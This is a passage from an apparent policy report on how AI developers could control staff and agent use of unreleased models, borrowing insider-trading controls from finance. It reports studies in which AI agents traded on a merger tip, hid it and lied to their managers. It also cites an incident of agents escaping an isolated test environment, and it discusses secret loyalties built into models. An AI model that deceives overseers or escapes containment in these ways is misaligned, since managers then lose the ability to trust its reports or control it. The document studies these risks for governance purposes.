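Outside reviews have the same emphasis. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that these reviews extend beyond particular models and security certificates to a company's wider controls. Reviews by METR and Apollo Research examined how models behave rather than how employees use them. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, relying mainly on interviews, written answers and a checklist of assumptions. OpenAI gave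 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, limited access to the written reasoning of two models.

### Several approvals for models without safeguards

Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought propose controls that resemble a bank's. For example, a researcher testing whether a helpful-only model can design a pathogen could use the model only through an interface that logs and monitors her requests, or only after several people had agreed. Reviewers would later compare her activity with her official duties. Projects that used a lot of computing power would need more approvals and closer review, because they could produce powerful new models without safeguards.

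They would also divide the work of building a model, so that different teams controlled different stages and several people reviewed all the code. They would keep this division even if AI could do the whole job, since an executive could otherwise order the AI to build a model secretly loyal to him. Once a model was finished, the developer would store a digital fingerprint of its weights in several safe places, so that any later tampering could be detected.

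A red team, a group that attacks its own organization's defenses to find weaknesses, would then try to obtain a model without safeguards or build a secret loyalty into a new one. A realistic attack would show whether a determined insider could get past the defenses, which the 2012 examinations of broker-dealers' procedures could not show.

The hardest problem is fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a particular task. Technical staff do it routinely, and it can remove a model's safeguards, so a researcher might be able to make her own helpful-only model without asking for the official one. Forethought's report offers no firm solution and calls for more research.

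Its authors are also unsure which rules would work best, and they accept that a powerful leader could remove many of them. They still expect the rules to help, partly because other powerful people would resist some of the changes, and partly because some leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. The point about resistance is more convincing for laws and government contracts, which a company can't change alone, than for internal procedures.

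### A decision before staff get access

In Apollo Research's primer, Stix and colleagues propose that a developer formally decide whether its staff may use a new model. An internal team would test the model, restrict access to it and report to an independent board. If the board approved internal use, it would write a policy specifying who could use the model and for what purpose. The policy could also cover other AI systems that use the model.

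This board would have more power than a bank's control room, which decides who may hear about a merger but can't stop the bank from advising on it. The proposal favors outside experts over employees because the experts would have fewer conflicts of interest. However, the company would still appoint them, and might choose people who were unlikely to refuse.

The idea draws on industries where regulators control dangerous products long before anyone sells them:

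| Product | What US rules require before sale |
|---|---|
| Dangerous pathogens, such as Ebola virus | Registration before an organization may possess them, with plans for security, biosafety and incidents, and a government security check |
| New chemicals, in research | An assessment of the health risks, and a warning to employees who may come into contact with them |
| New chemicals, in trials with a few customers | Permission from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), based on evidence of safety and a maximum number of people exposed |
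| New pesticides | An EPA permit for testing, based on earlier tests of toxicity |

These rules weaken the argument that regulation should wait until a product reaches the public. Stix and colleagues say that the limit on how many people may handle a new chemical inspired their internal usage policies. But the number of users is a poorer guide to danger with AI than with chemicals. Exposing 1,000 people to a toxic chemical is usually worse than exposing ten, but one malicious user of a model could do more harm than 1,000 honest ones.

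The plan is presented as a first prototype. It is voluntary, it covers only highly advanced systems, and its requirements apply only when a model shows specified warning signs. It recommends several safeguards at once, on the expectation that any single one will have holes. The plan is aimed at loss of control and seizures of power, and a model might show none of the warning signs and still help an employee make money dishonestly.

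### Reports that count who has access

Delaney and colleagues propose improving the reports that the laws already require. A developer would write one whenever its staff got access to a substantially more capable or riskier model, and would explain why internal use was safe. Regulators would not have to wait until the end of the quarter, as they do in the example of the January model.

The part about insiders would cover three subjects:

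- how much more the model helps with dangerous work than public models do
- how the company vets its staff, and what security violations it has recorded
- how many people have each level of access, and how the company monitors them

Even a simple count of the people with access to a model could be useful. If a developer reported that 40 people could use its helpful-only model in March and 400 could in June, a regulator could ask why without technical expertise. But weak access controls would make the count unreliable. At Virtu, such a report might have counted two logins and missed everyone who shared them.

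Delaney and colleagues would send this part of the report to regulators in confidence, because it could show a malicious employee how to avoid detection. They acknowledge that their recommendations exceed the legal minimum. A developer could leave out the access counts and still comply with the state laws, and a regulator that received the counts would usually have to trust that they were accurate.

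### Lessons from other security rules

Even a good reporting rule achieves little if the regulator can't enforce it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, compared seven sets of US security rules, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities and health records. It concluded that a system of security rules needs four things: a capable body to run it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or rewards.

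Their cases include failures of each kind. The electricity industry's standards were voluntary for years, and some companies ignored them until Congress made them enforceable in 2005. The office that investigates breaches of health records lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose substantially. Payment card companies required security scans, but some scanners missed known weaknesses, so insecure firms received certificates. The government was so slow to approve cloud computing services that some agencies used unapproved ones.

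The study sets out four options for AI security and rates each one:

| Option | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards, with inspections and penalties | High | High | High |
| Security conditions for selling AI to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low | Low |

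Finance combines the first and third options. The SEC enforces the law, while the self-regulatory body FINRA writes detailed rules and examines firms. Electricity is the closest of RAND's cases, since an industry group developed the standards and the federal government later approved and enforced them. A similar arrangement might work for AI because developers know far more about their models than any regulator does. But an industry body run by a handful of rival developers could easily set standards that suited all of them.

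The ratings are judgments by Mitch and colleagues, not measurements. They could not establish which rules produced the best security, because too little performance data was public. They interviewed 17 people, few of whom worked at AI developers at the time. They focused on protecting AI systems from theft, misuse and tampering, and did not examine how staff with legitimate access might profit from it.

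### An auditor who reports to the board

Most large financial firms have internal auditors, who check whether the firm's controls work and report directly to the board. Gomez and colleagues propose the same for AI developers. The EU's code already requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages its risks adequately, but it doesn't specify who.

The auditors could test a model's behavior, the systems around it or the company's decision-making. For misuse by staff, the systems matter most, because they include the logs and the controls on access to unreleased models. Auditors would need to interview staff and inspect those systems to confirm that anyone followed the rules. A review of the written policies alone could confirm only that the rules existed, and would have missed most of what went wrong at Janney and Morgan Stanley.

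Gomez and colleagues favor a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists. An entirely internal team would know the systems well, but outsiders might doubt its independence. An entirely external team would look more independent, but the company would have to share more secrets with it. They also cite guidance for banks on keeping auditors from reviewing controls they recently helped to design. The guidance comes from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision.

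Timing is a serious weakness. High-risk areas usually get an audit once a year, but major AI releases are about 110 days apart, according to the paper, so three models could come out between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. If one had begun on the day Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, it would have finished around the day of the announcement at the earliest.

Automatic checks would be faster. Every night, software could compare the accounts that can access a helpful-only model with the control room's list of approved testers and alert the auditors to any difference. This check would have caught a gap like Virtu's within a day. The authors caution that such systems are expensive, handle a lot of sensitive data and need auditing themselves.

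An internal auditor also depends on the board. If the chief executive controls the board, an auditor who finds a serious abuse may be unable to report it to anyone who can act on it. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that independence could be hard to preserve in companies still run by their founders.

### Finance's controls and their nearest AI equivalents

These proposals draw on finance only occasionally. RAND's one financial case is the payment card standard, which protects customers' data from thieves. Stix and colleagues examine industries that handle physical hazards, and Gomez and colleagues use the Basel guidance to discuss auditors' independence. None of these precedents concerns insider trading, so the comparison has to combine separate literatures on securities compliance and AI governance. The matches below are therefore approximate.

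The largest gap in the AI rules is the use of models for private profit, since the rules mostly address whether someone could cause a disaster. Access limits and logs would help with both problems, but only if reviewers also looked for employees who sell software flaws or build rival products.

| Control in finance | Nearest AI rule or proposal | Status | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to have policies against misuse | Safety frameworks under SB 53 and RAISE | Law | A minimum standard, and any duty to prevent misuse short of catastrophe |
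| Information barrier | The EU code's duty to protect against insider threats; usage policies from Stix and colleagues | Code for signatories; proposal | Agreed rules on who may use which model |
| Wall-crossing record | Approval by several people, from Forethought; access counts from Delaney and colleagues | Proposals | A legal duty to record who got access, when and why |
| Controls on people above the wall | Security that withstands senior executives, from Forethought | Proposal | A way to stop executives from removing it |
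| Restricted list and pre-clearance | Approval for research that could be misused, from Forethought | Proposal | An agreed list of uses, and any mention of personal profit |
| Watch list and surveillance | Logs that reviewers compare with each user's duties, from Forethought | Proposal | An outside record like an exchange's list of trades |
| Preset trading plan | Purposes that a board sets before access, from Stix and colleagues | Proposal | Limits on changing the purpose later |
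| Ban on trading other companies' shares | No close match | None | Rules on using a model, or knowledge of it, for outside gain |
| Internal audit | Audit of access and logging, from Gomez and colleagues | Proposal; the EU code requires some assurance to the board | Audits fast enough for new models |
| Examination by a regulator | Quarterly summaries under SB 53 and RAISE; inspections from Mitch and colleagues | Law for summaries; proposal for inspections | Power to check the summaries against the company's records |

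## AI agents that work on both sides of a barrier

Controls in finance assume that people hold the confidential information. A bank can list the employees who know about a merger, train them, and dismiss or report anyone who misuses the information. An AI agent fits this system badly because it may read confidential files for one employee and later answer another employee's questions.

### How an agent carries information

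The first AI tools in most offices were chatbots. According to Pereyra's *Agents and Ethical Walls* (2026), a lawyer using one worked on a single task in a single session and controlled what went in and what came out. Agents, by contrast, can review hundreds of documents and draft new ones without a person approving each step.

An agent needs access to files, which it often gets from its user or from the systems it connects to. Banks have always had employees with permissions they no longer needed, but most of those employees had no reason to open the files those permissions covered. If a banker asks an agent to "prepare everything we know about this client", the agent may search every connected system, as ACA Group points out. It can then quickly leak information through a forgotten permission.

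Many agents also keep notes from earlier tasks. *PiSAs* (2026), a test of agents that serve several users, measured how this memory affects privacy. When agents had both private and shared memory, the completeness of their work rose by 14 to 25 percentage points, but the rate at which information became visible to the wrong users also rose, from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%. The agents sent each other fewer messages because they could read the information in memory instead, so compliance staff who monitored only the messages could have missed much of the leakage.

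Telling an agent to keep secrets is not enough, because whether it should share a fact depends on who would receive it. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of leaks in conversations between agents, explains this with the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, a doctor may see a patient's records, but a loan officer may not.

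Executives and compliance staff above the wall have to make the same judgment, but there are few of them and they can be identified by name. An assistant that serves the whole bank is above the wall by default, and it takes part in thousands of conversations at once.

### A merger file and a trader's question

Suppose the bank advising the chemicals company gives all its staff the same AI assistant. On Monday, a banker on the deal asks it to summarize the deal file, which she has permission to read. The assistant writes a page that names the target, the price and the planned announcement date. It saves the page in a shared folder and keeps a note about the bid in its memory.

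On Thursday, a trader asks the assistant whether this is a good time to buy the target's shares. News of the merger could reach him in several ways:

| What the assistant does | What would prevent it |
|---|---|
| Opens the deal file, using its own broad access | Limiting it to files the trader may open |
| Finds Monday's summary in the shared folder | Giving the summary the same restrictions as the file |
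| Uses the note in its memory | Keeping separate memories for bankers and traders |
| Refuses to discuss this company, though it discusses others | Giving traders a separate assistant with no information about the deal |

An assistant that refuses to discuss a company can reveal that the firm holds inside information about it, just as a sudden trading ban can. A separate assistant without access to that information would avoid this, because it would answer from public sources as it does for any other company.

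Suppose the assistant uses its memory and replies that the shares look cheap, without explaining why. The trader buys 50,000. When the merger becomes public, the banker can truthfully say that she told nobody, and the trader that nobody told him. The bank's file system shows that he never opened the deal file, and he never went through a wall-crossing. Investigators could connect the two employees only if the bank had recorded what the assistant retrieved before it answered him.

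It is unclear who would be liable. Michael and colleagues note that no reported case has yet dealt with insider trading by or through an AI model. They expect the SEC to look at the people around the model, such as whoever approved its data sources and set its permissions. If none of them realized that the assistant could pass on news of the merger, fraud would be hard to prove, because it requires intent. But the bank could still have broken Section 15(g).

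### What advisers tell financial firms

Regulators have mostly left firms to apply existing rules to AI. Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) describes the American rules as technology-neutral. According to ACA Group, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans no extra rules for AI and holds firms and their senior managers accountable if AI contributes to a poor outcome. Most of the advice therefore extends existing barriers to software.

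ACA Group's rule that a tool should have no wider access than its user would keep the trader's assistant out of the deal file, but it might not cover the assistant's memory. Michael and colleagues suggest also separating data by deal team or company, and encrypting restricted data separately. They worry that agents could put documents from several deals into one shared store, where a model could work out connections between them. They also warn that someone on the wrong side of a barrier might get access to the other side's model.

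The labels ACA Group recommends for restricted files take effect before an AI tool reads the files. Checking the tool's answers afterward is harder. A filter could easily catch a takeover target's name next to the word "merger", but not a remark that the target's shares look cheap.

Manabat's *Artificial Insider*, an article in the American Criminal Law Review Online, proposes that each team have its own license for an AI system. If that is too cumbersome, a firm could have a separate license for each level of seniority. Licensing by seniority would stop a junior employee from learning what executives know, but it would do little to maintain an information barrier, since a senior banker and a senior trader would share a system.

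ACA Group wants firms to log who used a tool, which sources it searched, what it produced and whether anyone relied on the answer. Duane Morris expects firms that already treat AI logs as business records to be among the best prepared for future regulation. The log also has to show which employee each agent was working for. If every agent used the same account, the bank would repeat the problem of Virtu's shared logins. Gesmer Updegrove thinks the Virtu settlement matters more than its modest penalty suggests, because so much of the market now depends on AI.

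Strict controls can also push staff toward tools the firm doesn't manage. Manabat cites a survey in which 80% of American office workers used AI at work but only 22% relied entirely on tools from their employers. In another, 38% of employees had shared sensitive work information with AI tools. A banker whose approved assistant can't open a deal file might paste the file's contents into a public chatbot, and the bank would have no log of that.

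### An insider that nobody can punish

Manabat argues that AI needs its own insider-trading policies because the law relies on deterrents that work only on people. A banker who considers trading on a tip may fear shame, a lawsuit or prison, but an AI system can't go to prison or pay a fine. Manabat thinks an AI system poses a different risk from a person even if developers have trained it to follow human moral judgment.

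The point about punishment is right, but deterrents sometimes fail on people too. At Morgan Stanley, Passi faced all of them and leaked anyway. An agent also lacks some human motives for leaking, such as paying off debts or tipping off a brother-in-law. Since punishment does not deter agents, penalties have to fall on the firm, which decides what its agents can access. A duty like Section 15(g) suits this approach better than the ban on insider trading, because a regulator can enforce it without proving intent.

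Government security rules have a similar problem. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that most American definitions of an insider refer to a person or to personnel. Programs built on those definitions may not cover AI models, even though the military now uses models on classified networks and its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. The paper argues that a model with authorized access could leak, sabotage or steal as a human insider can, deliberately or by mistake.

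One recommendation is to adapt the checks that the government applies to people with security clearances. An agency would test a model in conditions like those of its job, monitor it continuously and block harmful actions. The agency would also decide in advance which behavior would lead it to revoke the model's access. Further controls should prevent harm even if a model got past the tests and monitoring.

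Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. An agency can suspend one analyst and keep the rest working. If it finds a dangerous flaw in a model, every copy probably has the same flaw, and suspending them all could stop work across the agency. Managers would therefore be under pressure to leave the model running.

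Both works rely heavily on laboratory tests. Manabat acknowledges that researchers designed the tests to provoke bad behavior, and knew of no real case of insider trading by a misaligned AI system.

### GPT-4 and the merger tip

Members of the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce presented the best-known test at the country's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, using work by Apollo Research. According to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*, Apollo said the test showed a real AI model deceiving its users without being told to.

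In a simulation, the researchers told GPT-4 to manage a portfolio for an invented investment firm. It could look up market data, trade shares and send messages. Live Science's *ChatGPT will lie, cheat and use insider trading when under pressure* describes three sources of pressure. A manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed better results, the model tried and failed to find safer trades, and a colleague predicted a downturn. Another message then gave the model a tip about a merger and made clear that management disapproved of insider trading.

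In one run, GPT-4 reasoned that "the risk associated with not acting seems to outweigh the insider trading risk", according to Hampshire (2023), in *What does AI insider trading mean for regulation?*. It bought the shares and then had to explain the trade to its manager. The researchers also changed the instructions and the pressure. *GPT-4 Wouldn’t Lie to Me . . . Would It?* gives these results:

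| Version of the test | Runs in which GPT-4 bought the shares | Share of those trades in which it hid the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 75% | about 78% |
| Instructions discouraged illegal trades | about 8% | about 95% |
| No email about poor results | 10% | 61% |
| No pressure | 0% | Not applicable |

When the researchers asked the model whether it had known about the merger, it said no about 88% of the time. So in the standard version, it traded, hid the tip and then lied about it in roughly half of all runs. Live Science contradicts the last row, reporting that no version of the test brought the rate to zero.

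Discouraging illegal trades reduced hidden insider trades from about 59% of runs to about 8%. But when the model still traded on the tip, it nearly always hid the tip, so a manager who relied on its reports would have missed almost all of those trades.

### Later models in the same scenario

GPT-4 is now an old model. Onyame and his co-authors reran the scenario with seven others, including versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3, for a paper published in October 2026. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one agent gathered information, one recommended a strategy and one decided. They varied the instructions from ethical to ruthless and used five kinds of pressure. These were the averages over all runs:

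| Result | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Traded, hid the tip and kept lying when asked | 31.0% | 62.2% |
| The same, after honesty training | 16% | 30% |
| The same, after a second stage of training | 6% | 15% |

Teams did more harm than single agents mainly because they traded more often. After trading, both hid the tip about 91% of the time. Part of the difference may come from how the teams were set up, since the first agent's job was to pass on relevant private information as well as public information. A bank that divided work among agents this way would let private information bypass its own barrier.

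The honesty training used general examples and none about insider trading, so its effect on this test is encouraging. In the second stage, a smaller model already trained for honesty guided each model's own answers. Even so, teams whose firm's survival was at stake traded and kept lying in 28% of runs. Another AI model judged all the results and may have made mistakes.

The two studies used different mixes of instructions and pressure, so the 35.4% for single agents doesn't show that models have improved since GPT-4's 75%.

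*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) examines why a model hides the tip, using two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. The preference for hiding it was stronger when the manager did not already know about it, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The effect depended heavily on wording. For Gemma, it was 59 points when the question was framed positively and eight when it was framed negatively.

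Shkolnikov argues that none of this shows that a model has a deceptive aim of its own, because the prompt supplies both the role and the goal. Telling the models outright to hide the source increased concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving them only a goal and a reason to hide it. This is a fair objection to some claims about the 2023 test, but it is less reassuring for a bank, which would also give its trading agent a role and a profit target.

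Both studies used models whose weights anyone can download, and none of them is among the most capable of 2026. The results are therefore weak evidence about the agents an AI developer would run internally.

### Rules for a developer's own agents

An AI developer could adopt most of the advice to banks, but it should give agents less access than their users have. Suppose an engineer who can change a model's safeguards asks an agent to speed up some training code. The agent needs the code but not her power over the safeguards. It should get only the permissions that the task requires and that she also has. Anthropic applied part of this principle when it gave Mythos Preview no permission to manage access controls.

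The control room's register of people with access to unreleased models should also list each agent, along with the employee and project it works for. The log should include what an agent read from memory and what it received from other agents, because these were the only traces of the trader's tip in the merger example.

An agent's memory should be limited to one project and deleted when the project ends. This would lose some of the benefit that *PiSAs* measured, but the developer could then start a fresh copy of the agent without the project's confidential information. A bank can't do this with a banker who knows about a merger, so it has to restrict her until the news is public.

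That works only if the secret is not in the model itself. Manabat advises financial firms to use systems that do not train on what staff enter. This advice is particularly relevant to AI developers, who constantly train new models and would find their own staff's sessions useful as data. If sessions from a restricted project went into training, the next model might reveal the secret to anyone who used it, and deleting its memory would not prevent this.

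Messages between agents need similar limits. Shkolnikov describes an incident involving Hugging Face in which agents taking a cybersecurity test exchanged messages through outside storage, escaped the environment meant to isolate them, and broke into another organization's systems. An agent on a restricted project should be able to message only agents on the same project. If another agent needs the information, a person should approve the transfer, as in a wall-crossing, and that agent should then work under the same restrictions.

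Manabat would require human approval for every action that an AI system selects, which would be as impractical for a developer as approving every prompt. The developer could instead require approval whenever an agent sends anything outside its project, adding this to the short list of acts that always need approval.

Developers can also test agents much more thoroughly than banks can test people. The control room could plant a fake launch date in one project's files, then ask an agent on another project 1,000 questions that might lead it to reveal the date. If the date never appeared, the true leak rate for questions of that kind would probably be below 0.3%. The control room would have to repeat the test for each new model and each change in permissions, and the test would cover only the questions someone had thought to ask.

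A developer can also change the model, for example with honesty training like that of Onyame and colleagues. Because that training did not eliminate deception, it should supplement access limits and logs. Managers could also avoid telling agents that the company's survival depends on their results, although an agent that reads company email might find the same message there.

None of these rules would do much about an executive who directs agents to do something harmful, as Davidson and his co-authors fear. The more work a developer gives agents, the fewer employees will see what its leaders are doing, so someone outside the leaders' control needs to be able to read the agents' logs.

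## Where the comparison with insider trading fails

Insider-trading rules can deal with facts, such as news of a merger, even when an AI agent carries them across an information barrier. An unreleased model, however, is mostly an ability to do things. This isn't the only difference, but it weakens every control that a developer might copy from finance.

### Disclose or abstain

Anyone who holds inside information must either disclose it or abstain from trading. Manabat traces this rule to a 1961 SEC decision. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, adopted it in *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* (1968).

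In November 1963, Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled a test hole in Ontario and found remarkably rich ore. The company kept the find secret while it acquired the surrounding land. Over the next five months, four people who knew about the hole spent more than $100,000 on the company's shares and call options. The share price rose from about $17 when drilling began to $58 one month after the company announced the discovery.

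The court held that insiders should not have traded until investors had the news. It also faulted a director who phoned his broker minutes after the company read its announcement to reporters, because the news had not yet reached the public.

Neither half of the disclose-or-abstain rule suits an unreleased model. Texas Gulf Sulphur could disclose its ore discovery by publishing a few numbers. If an AI developer published a description of its model, outsiders would know what it could do but still couldn't use it. To remove the insiders' advantage, the developer would have to release the model itself, which might be dangerous. And employees whose job is to use the model can't abstain from using it.

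However, a banker on a merger also works with MNPI all day and abstains only from trading on it. A developer could let staff use an unreleased model for work and ban private use until the public has the same version. This is probably the closest workable equivalent to a trading ban, but it would be harder to enforce. News of the ore mattered mainly to one company's shares, which can go on a restricted list, whereas a model might help with almost anything, and private use often leaves no trace outside the developer.

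### An engineer who reads public filings

Suppose Ruth, an engineer at an AI developer, has an unreleased model read the public filings of 3,000 companies one Saturday. The model works out from footnotes in a furniture retailer's reports and its suppliers' accounts that the retailer is selling far less than investors think. Ruth buys put options on the retailer's shares and makes $80,000 when the retailer reports earnings. She knows nobody at the retailer and has no confidential information about it.

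Many people would find this unfair. It is probably not insider trading, although no reported case has tested this.

The forecast could well be material, because a reasonable investor who knew how good the model was would have wanted to see the forecast before buying the retailer's shares.

It is harder to say whether the forecast was nonpublic. Only Ruth had seen it, but every fact behind it was in public filings. In the mine case, the Second Circuit held that insiders need not share their "superior financial or other expert analysis". The judges wanted investors to have equal access to the basic facts, and accepted that some would interpret them better than others. Ruth's advantage is of that kind, though the judges were presumably thinking of human analysts, not a machine that reads 3,000 companies' filings in an afternoon.

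Ruth also owed no duty to the retailer or to the people who sold her the options. As Manabat notes, the Supreme Court has held that people who trade in the same market have no general duty to one another. She did owe a duty to her employer, so prosecutors would need the misappropriation theory. They would then have to identify the confidential information she took from her employer, but her employer had never seen the forecast.

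The mosaic theory would help her too. It lets an analyst lawfully combine public facts with minor private ones, even if the complete picture is material. The SEC accepted this in 2000, when it adopted a rule against companies giving important news to favored investors first. It thought analysts provided a valuable service when they drew material conclusions from details that would mean little to an ordinary investor. AI models may turn out to be very good at drawing such conclusions.

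The mosaic theory doesn't protect a trader if any single piece of their information is both material and nonpublic. *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*, by Axelrod and Engelmyer, names three well-known defendants who tried this argument and lost, including the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam.

Nan Huang, a data analyst at the bank Capital One, made forecasts much like Ruth's, but from confidential data. He searched the bank's records of customers' card purchases thousands of times to predict whether companies would meet their revenue expectations. He made over $1.4 million and received a two-year prison sentence (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia, *Former Capital One Analyst Sentenced for Insider Trading*, 2024). Ruth would be in his position if the model had also read sales data that the retailer had given her employer in confidence.

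Analysis itself can also be confidential if an employer plans to publish it. R. Foster Winans wrote for a Wall Street Journal column that moved the prices of the stocks it discussed. He told stockbrokers what the column would contain, and the scheme made $690,000, according to the SEC Historical Society. The U.S. Supreme Court split evenly on whether this was securities fraud in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), which left the convictions in place. The Court accepted the misappropriation theory ten years later in O'Hagan's case.

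Small changes to Ruth's Saturday could therefore change the legal result:

| What Ruth does | Is it probably securities fraud? |
|---|---|
| Has the model read only public filings | No |
| Adds sales data that the retailer gave her employer in confidence | Yes, if the data is material |
| Trades on a forecast that her employer is about to publish | Yes, if publication is likely to move the price |
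| Gets a secret from a friend at the retailer, then asks the model about the shares | It may depend on the court |

In the last case, Ruth could claim she traded on the model's analysis and not on the secret. Axelrod and Engelmyer explain that courts disagree about this defense. In New York, prosecutors need to prove only that she knowingly had the information when she traded. In California, where many AI developers have their headquarters, a criminal conviction requires proof that she used it. The SEC's rule follows the New York approach, but some courts have ignored it, and the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

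Defendants could already cite a few web searches to justify a trade, but a good model would write a much more convincing case for it. The developer's log might defeat this defense by showing that Ruth consulted the model only after hearing the secret.

### Breaking a company rule

If Ruth's employer bans private use of the model, she has broken its policy even if she read only public filings. She could also be charged with wire fraud, which doesn't require a securities violation.

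Winans's case is the closest precedent. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the mail and wire fraud convictions, although the defendants' lawyer had argued that a company's work rule "does not have the force of criminal law". The justices held that the Journal had a property right in the exclusive use of its columns before publication, that Winans had exploited this property while pretending to protect it, and that the Journal did not have to lose money for this to be fraud.

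A prosecutor could argue that Ruth did the same with the model. The OpenSea ruling would be less of an obstacle than in Spagnuolo's case, since an unreleased model plainly has commercial value. But the Journal's property was information, and Ruth took none. She used a tool and left it unchanged. If that were fraud, an accountant who secretly did her own taxes on office software might be a criminal too, and courts would probably hesitate to go that far.

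A developer that objects to what Ruth did can't rely on securities law, so it should ban such conduct explicitly. It could also make staff agree in advance to hand over any profits from it.

### Fewer users and fewer witnesses

Letting fewer people use a model reduces the risk of a leak, but it also leaves fewer colleagues who might report misuse.

Suppose each person with access to a model has a 1% chance of leaking it. Suppose also that one of them is using it to plan a seizure of power, that all the others can see this, and that each has a 10% chance of reporting him. If they all act independently, the two risks move in opposite directions as the group grows:

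| People with access | Chance of at least one leak | Chance that nobody reports the plot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 5 | 5% | 66% |
| 20 | 18% | 14% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.003% |

The 1% and 10% figures are invented, and colleagues don't act independently. A chief executive who chose four loyal friends would run less risk of exposure than the second row implies.

People don't need to use a model to see how others use it. The developer could let five people use a dangerous function and let 95 others, including board members and outside auditors, read the records. Those 95 might leak what they read, but they couldn't leak a model they had no access to. Banks already separate these roles to some extent, since control-room staff monitor deals they don't work on.

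Oversight doesn't remove the users' advantage, however. If five people are getting political advice from a model far better than anyone else's, the overseers may not understand what they are reading. In Forethought's report, Davidson and his co-authors therefore want other parties to have strong AI as well. They would share each capability differently:

- **Military research:** access would stay narrow, but several government bodies would oversee its development and use.
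- **Hacking:** people who protect critical systems would get it first, and several parties would monitor them.
- **AI research:** employees and auditors would have it, so that nobody could build a secret loyalty too sophisticated for others to detect.
- **Strategy:** the public would usually have it. If that was too risky, the developer would still share it with staff, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments.

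This largely reconciles the two concerns. One malicious user of an AI that can design weapons could cause a disaster, so few people should have access to one. Good strategic advice is dangerous mainly when only a few people have it. Hacking ability is harder to handle because it is dangerous both when many people have it and when very few do.

The plan depends on separating a model's functions, which Anthropic has already done for customers with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A developer could give most staff the version with some functions blocked and log all use of the other.

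The same limits would have to apply to executives, who might otherwise keep the dangerous capabilities for themselves. Banning a dangerous capability for everyone would still leave a risk, because the first person to get around the safeguards would be the only one who had it.

### When the company benefits

Controls at banks mostly protect clients and markets from the staff, and do less to stop a company from exploiting its own secrets. Texas Gulf Sulphur's insiders broke the law by buying its shares, but the court called the company's plan to acquire the surrounding land legitimate, although the secrecy presumably kept the price down. Similarly, Winans's fraud was against the Journal. If the Journal had bought the stocks itself before publishing, prosecutors could not have used the same theory, because the Journal would not have been deceived.

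An AI developer that uses its best model to overtake its own customers is closer to the Journal than to Winans. A chief executive who uses the model for her own ends with the board's approval is also closer to the Journal.

Finance's treatment of executives above the wall is only a partial answer. Banks can record what these executives learn and review the trading they influence, but the 2012 examiners found firms that did neither. Logging executives' use of an AI model would restrain them only if someone they can't fire reads the log.

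### Examiners, prosecutors and whistleblowers

Outsiders enforce the rules in finance. Examiners inspect firms' records, prosecutors can seek prison sentences, and the SEC pays some whistleblowers for information. AI developers face much less outside enforcement.

California and New York have no independent way to verify what developers report about internal use. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. They add that drug companies must give regulators their trial plans before testing begins. Inspectors work in nuclear plants even though the plants have dangerous secrets, which makes them a useful precedent if AI developers object that inspectors would endanger their own secrets.

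Prosecutors can already charge an AI developer's staff for trading on secret facts. According to Akin Gump's *DOJ and CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases in Prediction Markets*, the cases against Spagnuolo and Van Dyke rest on the theory that people who learn secrets through a position of trust may not bet on them for personal gain. That theory would cover an engineer who bets on a launch date, and the same principle underlies the SEC's case about shadow trading. The theory doesn't obviously cover Ruth, who used a model but learned no secret from her employer.

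An engineer who sold software flaws to criminals would probably break other laws, but someone would have to discover the misuse before those laws could be enforced. The SEC looks for insider trading and refers some cases to prosecutors. Manabat notes that SEC staff consider factors such as the size of the harm and whether the person has offended before. No agency has an equivalent job for the misuse of unreleased models.

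Whistleblowers could fill some of this gap, but they have less support in AI than in finance. California protects some whistleblowers at AI developers, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a public dispute over its nondisclosure agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticizes the policy for lacking specific guarantees and for sending reports through the legal team, which would also defend the company. Anthropic was about to publish its own policy when the article appeared in late 2025.

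Other companies have been less welcoming. The AI Whistleblowing Initiative, which campaigns for companies to publish these policies, told Transformer that one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter. The group did not name the company.

The financial incentives to report misconduct also differ at AI developers. A bank employee who reports insider trading to the SEC may receive a reward. Most OpenAI staff can lose their jobs at short notice, and valuable future payouts with them. Even if an engineer kept her job, her report might lower the value of her own shares. Lawmakers could offer rewards for reporting the misuse of models, but to pay for these out of fines, as they might in finance, they would first have to create the fines.

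Finance also built its system slowly. Congress did not require brokers to have policies against misusing inside information until 1988, 27 years after the SEC's 1961 decision. The state laws on internal AI use date only from 2025, so enforcement may well improve. But a merger secret was about as dangerous in 1988 as in 1961, whereas AI models are improving quickly, so regulators may not have decades to catch up.

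### Harm that money can't repair

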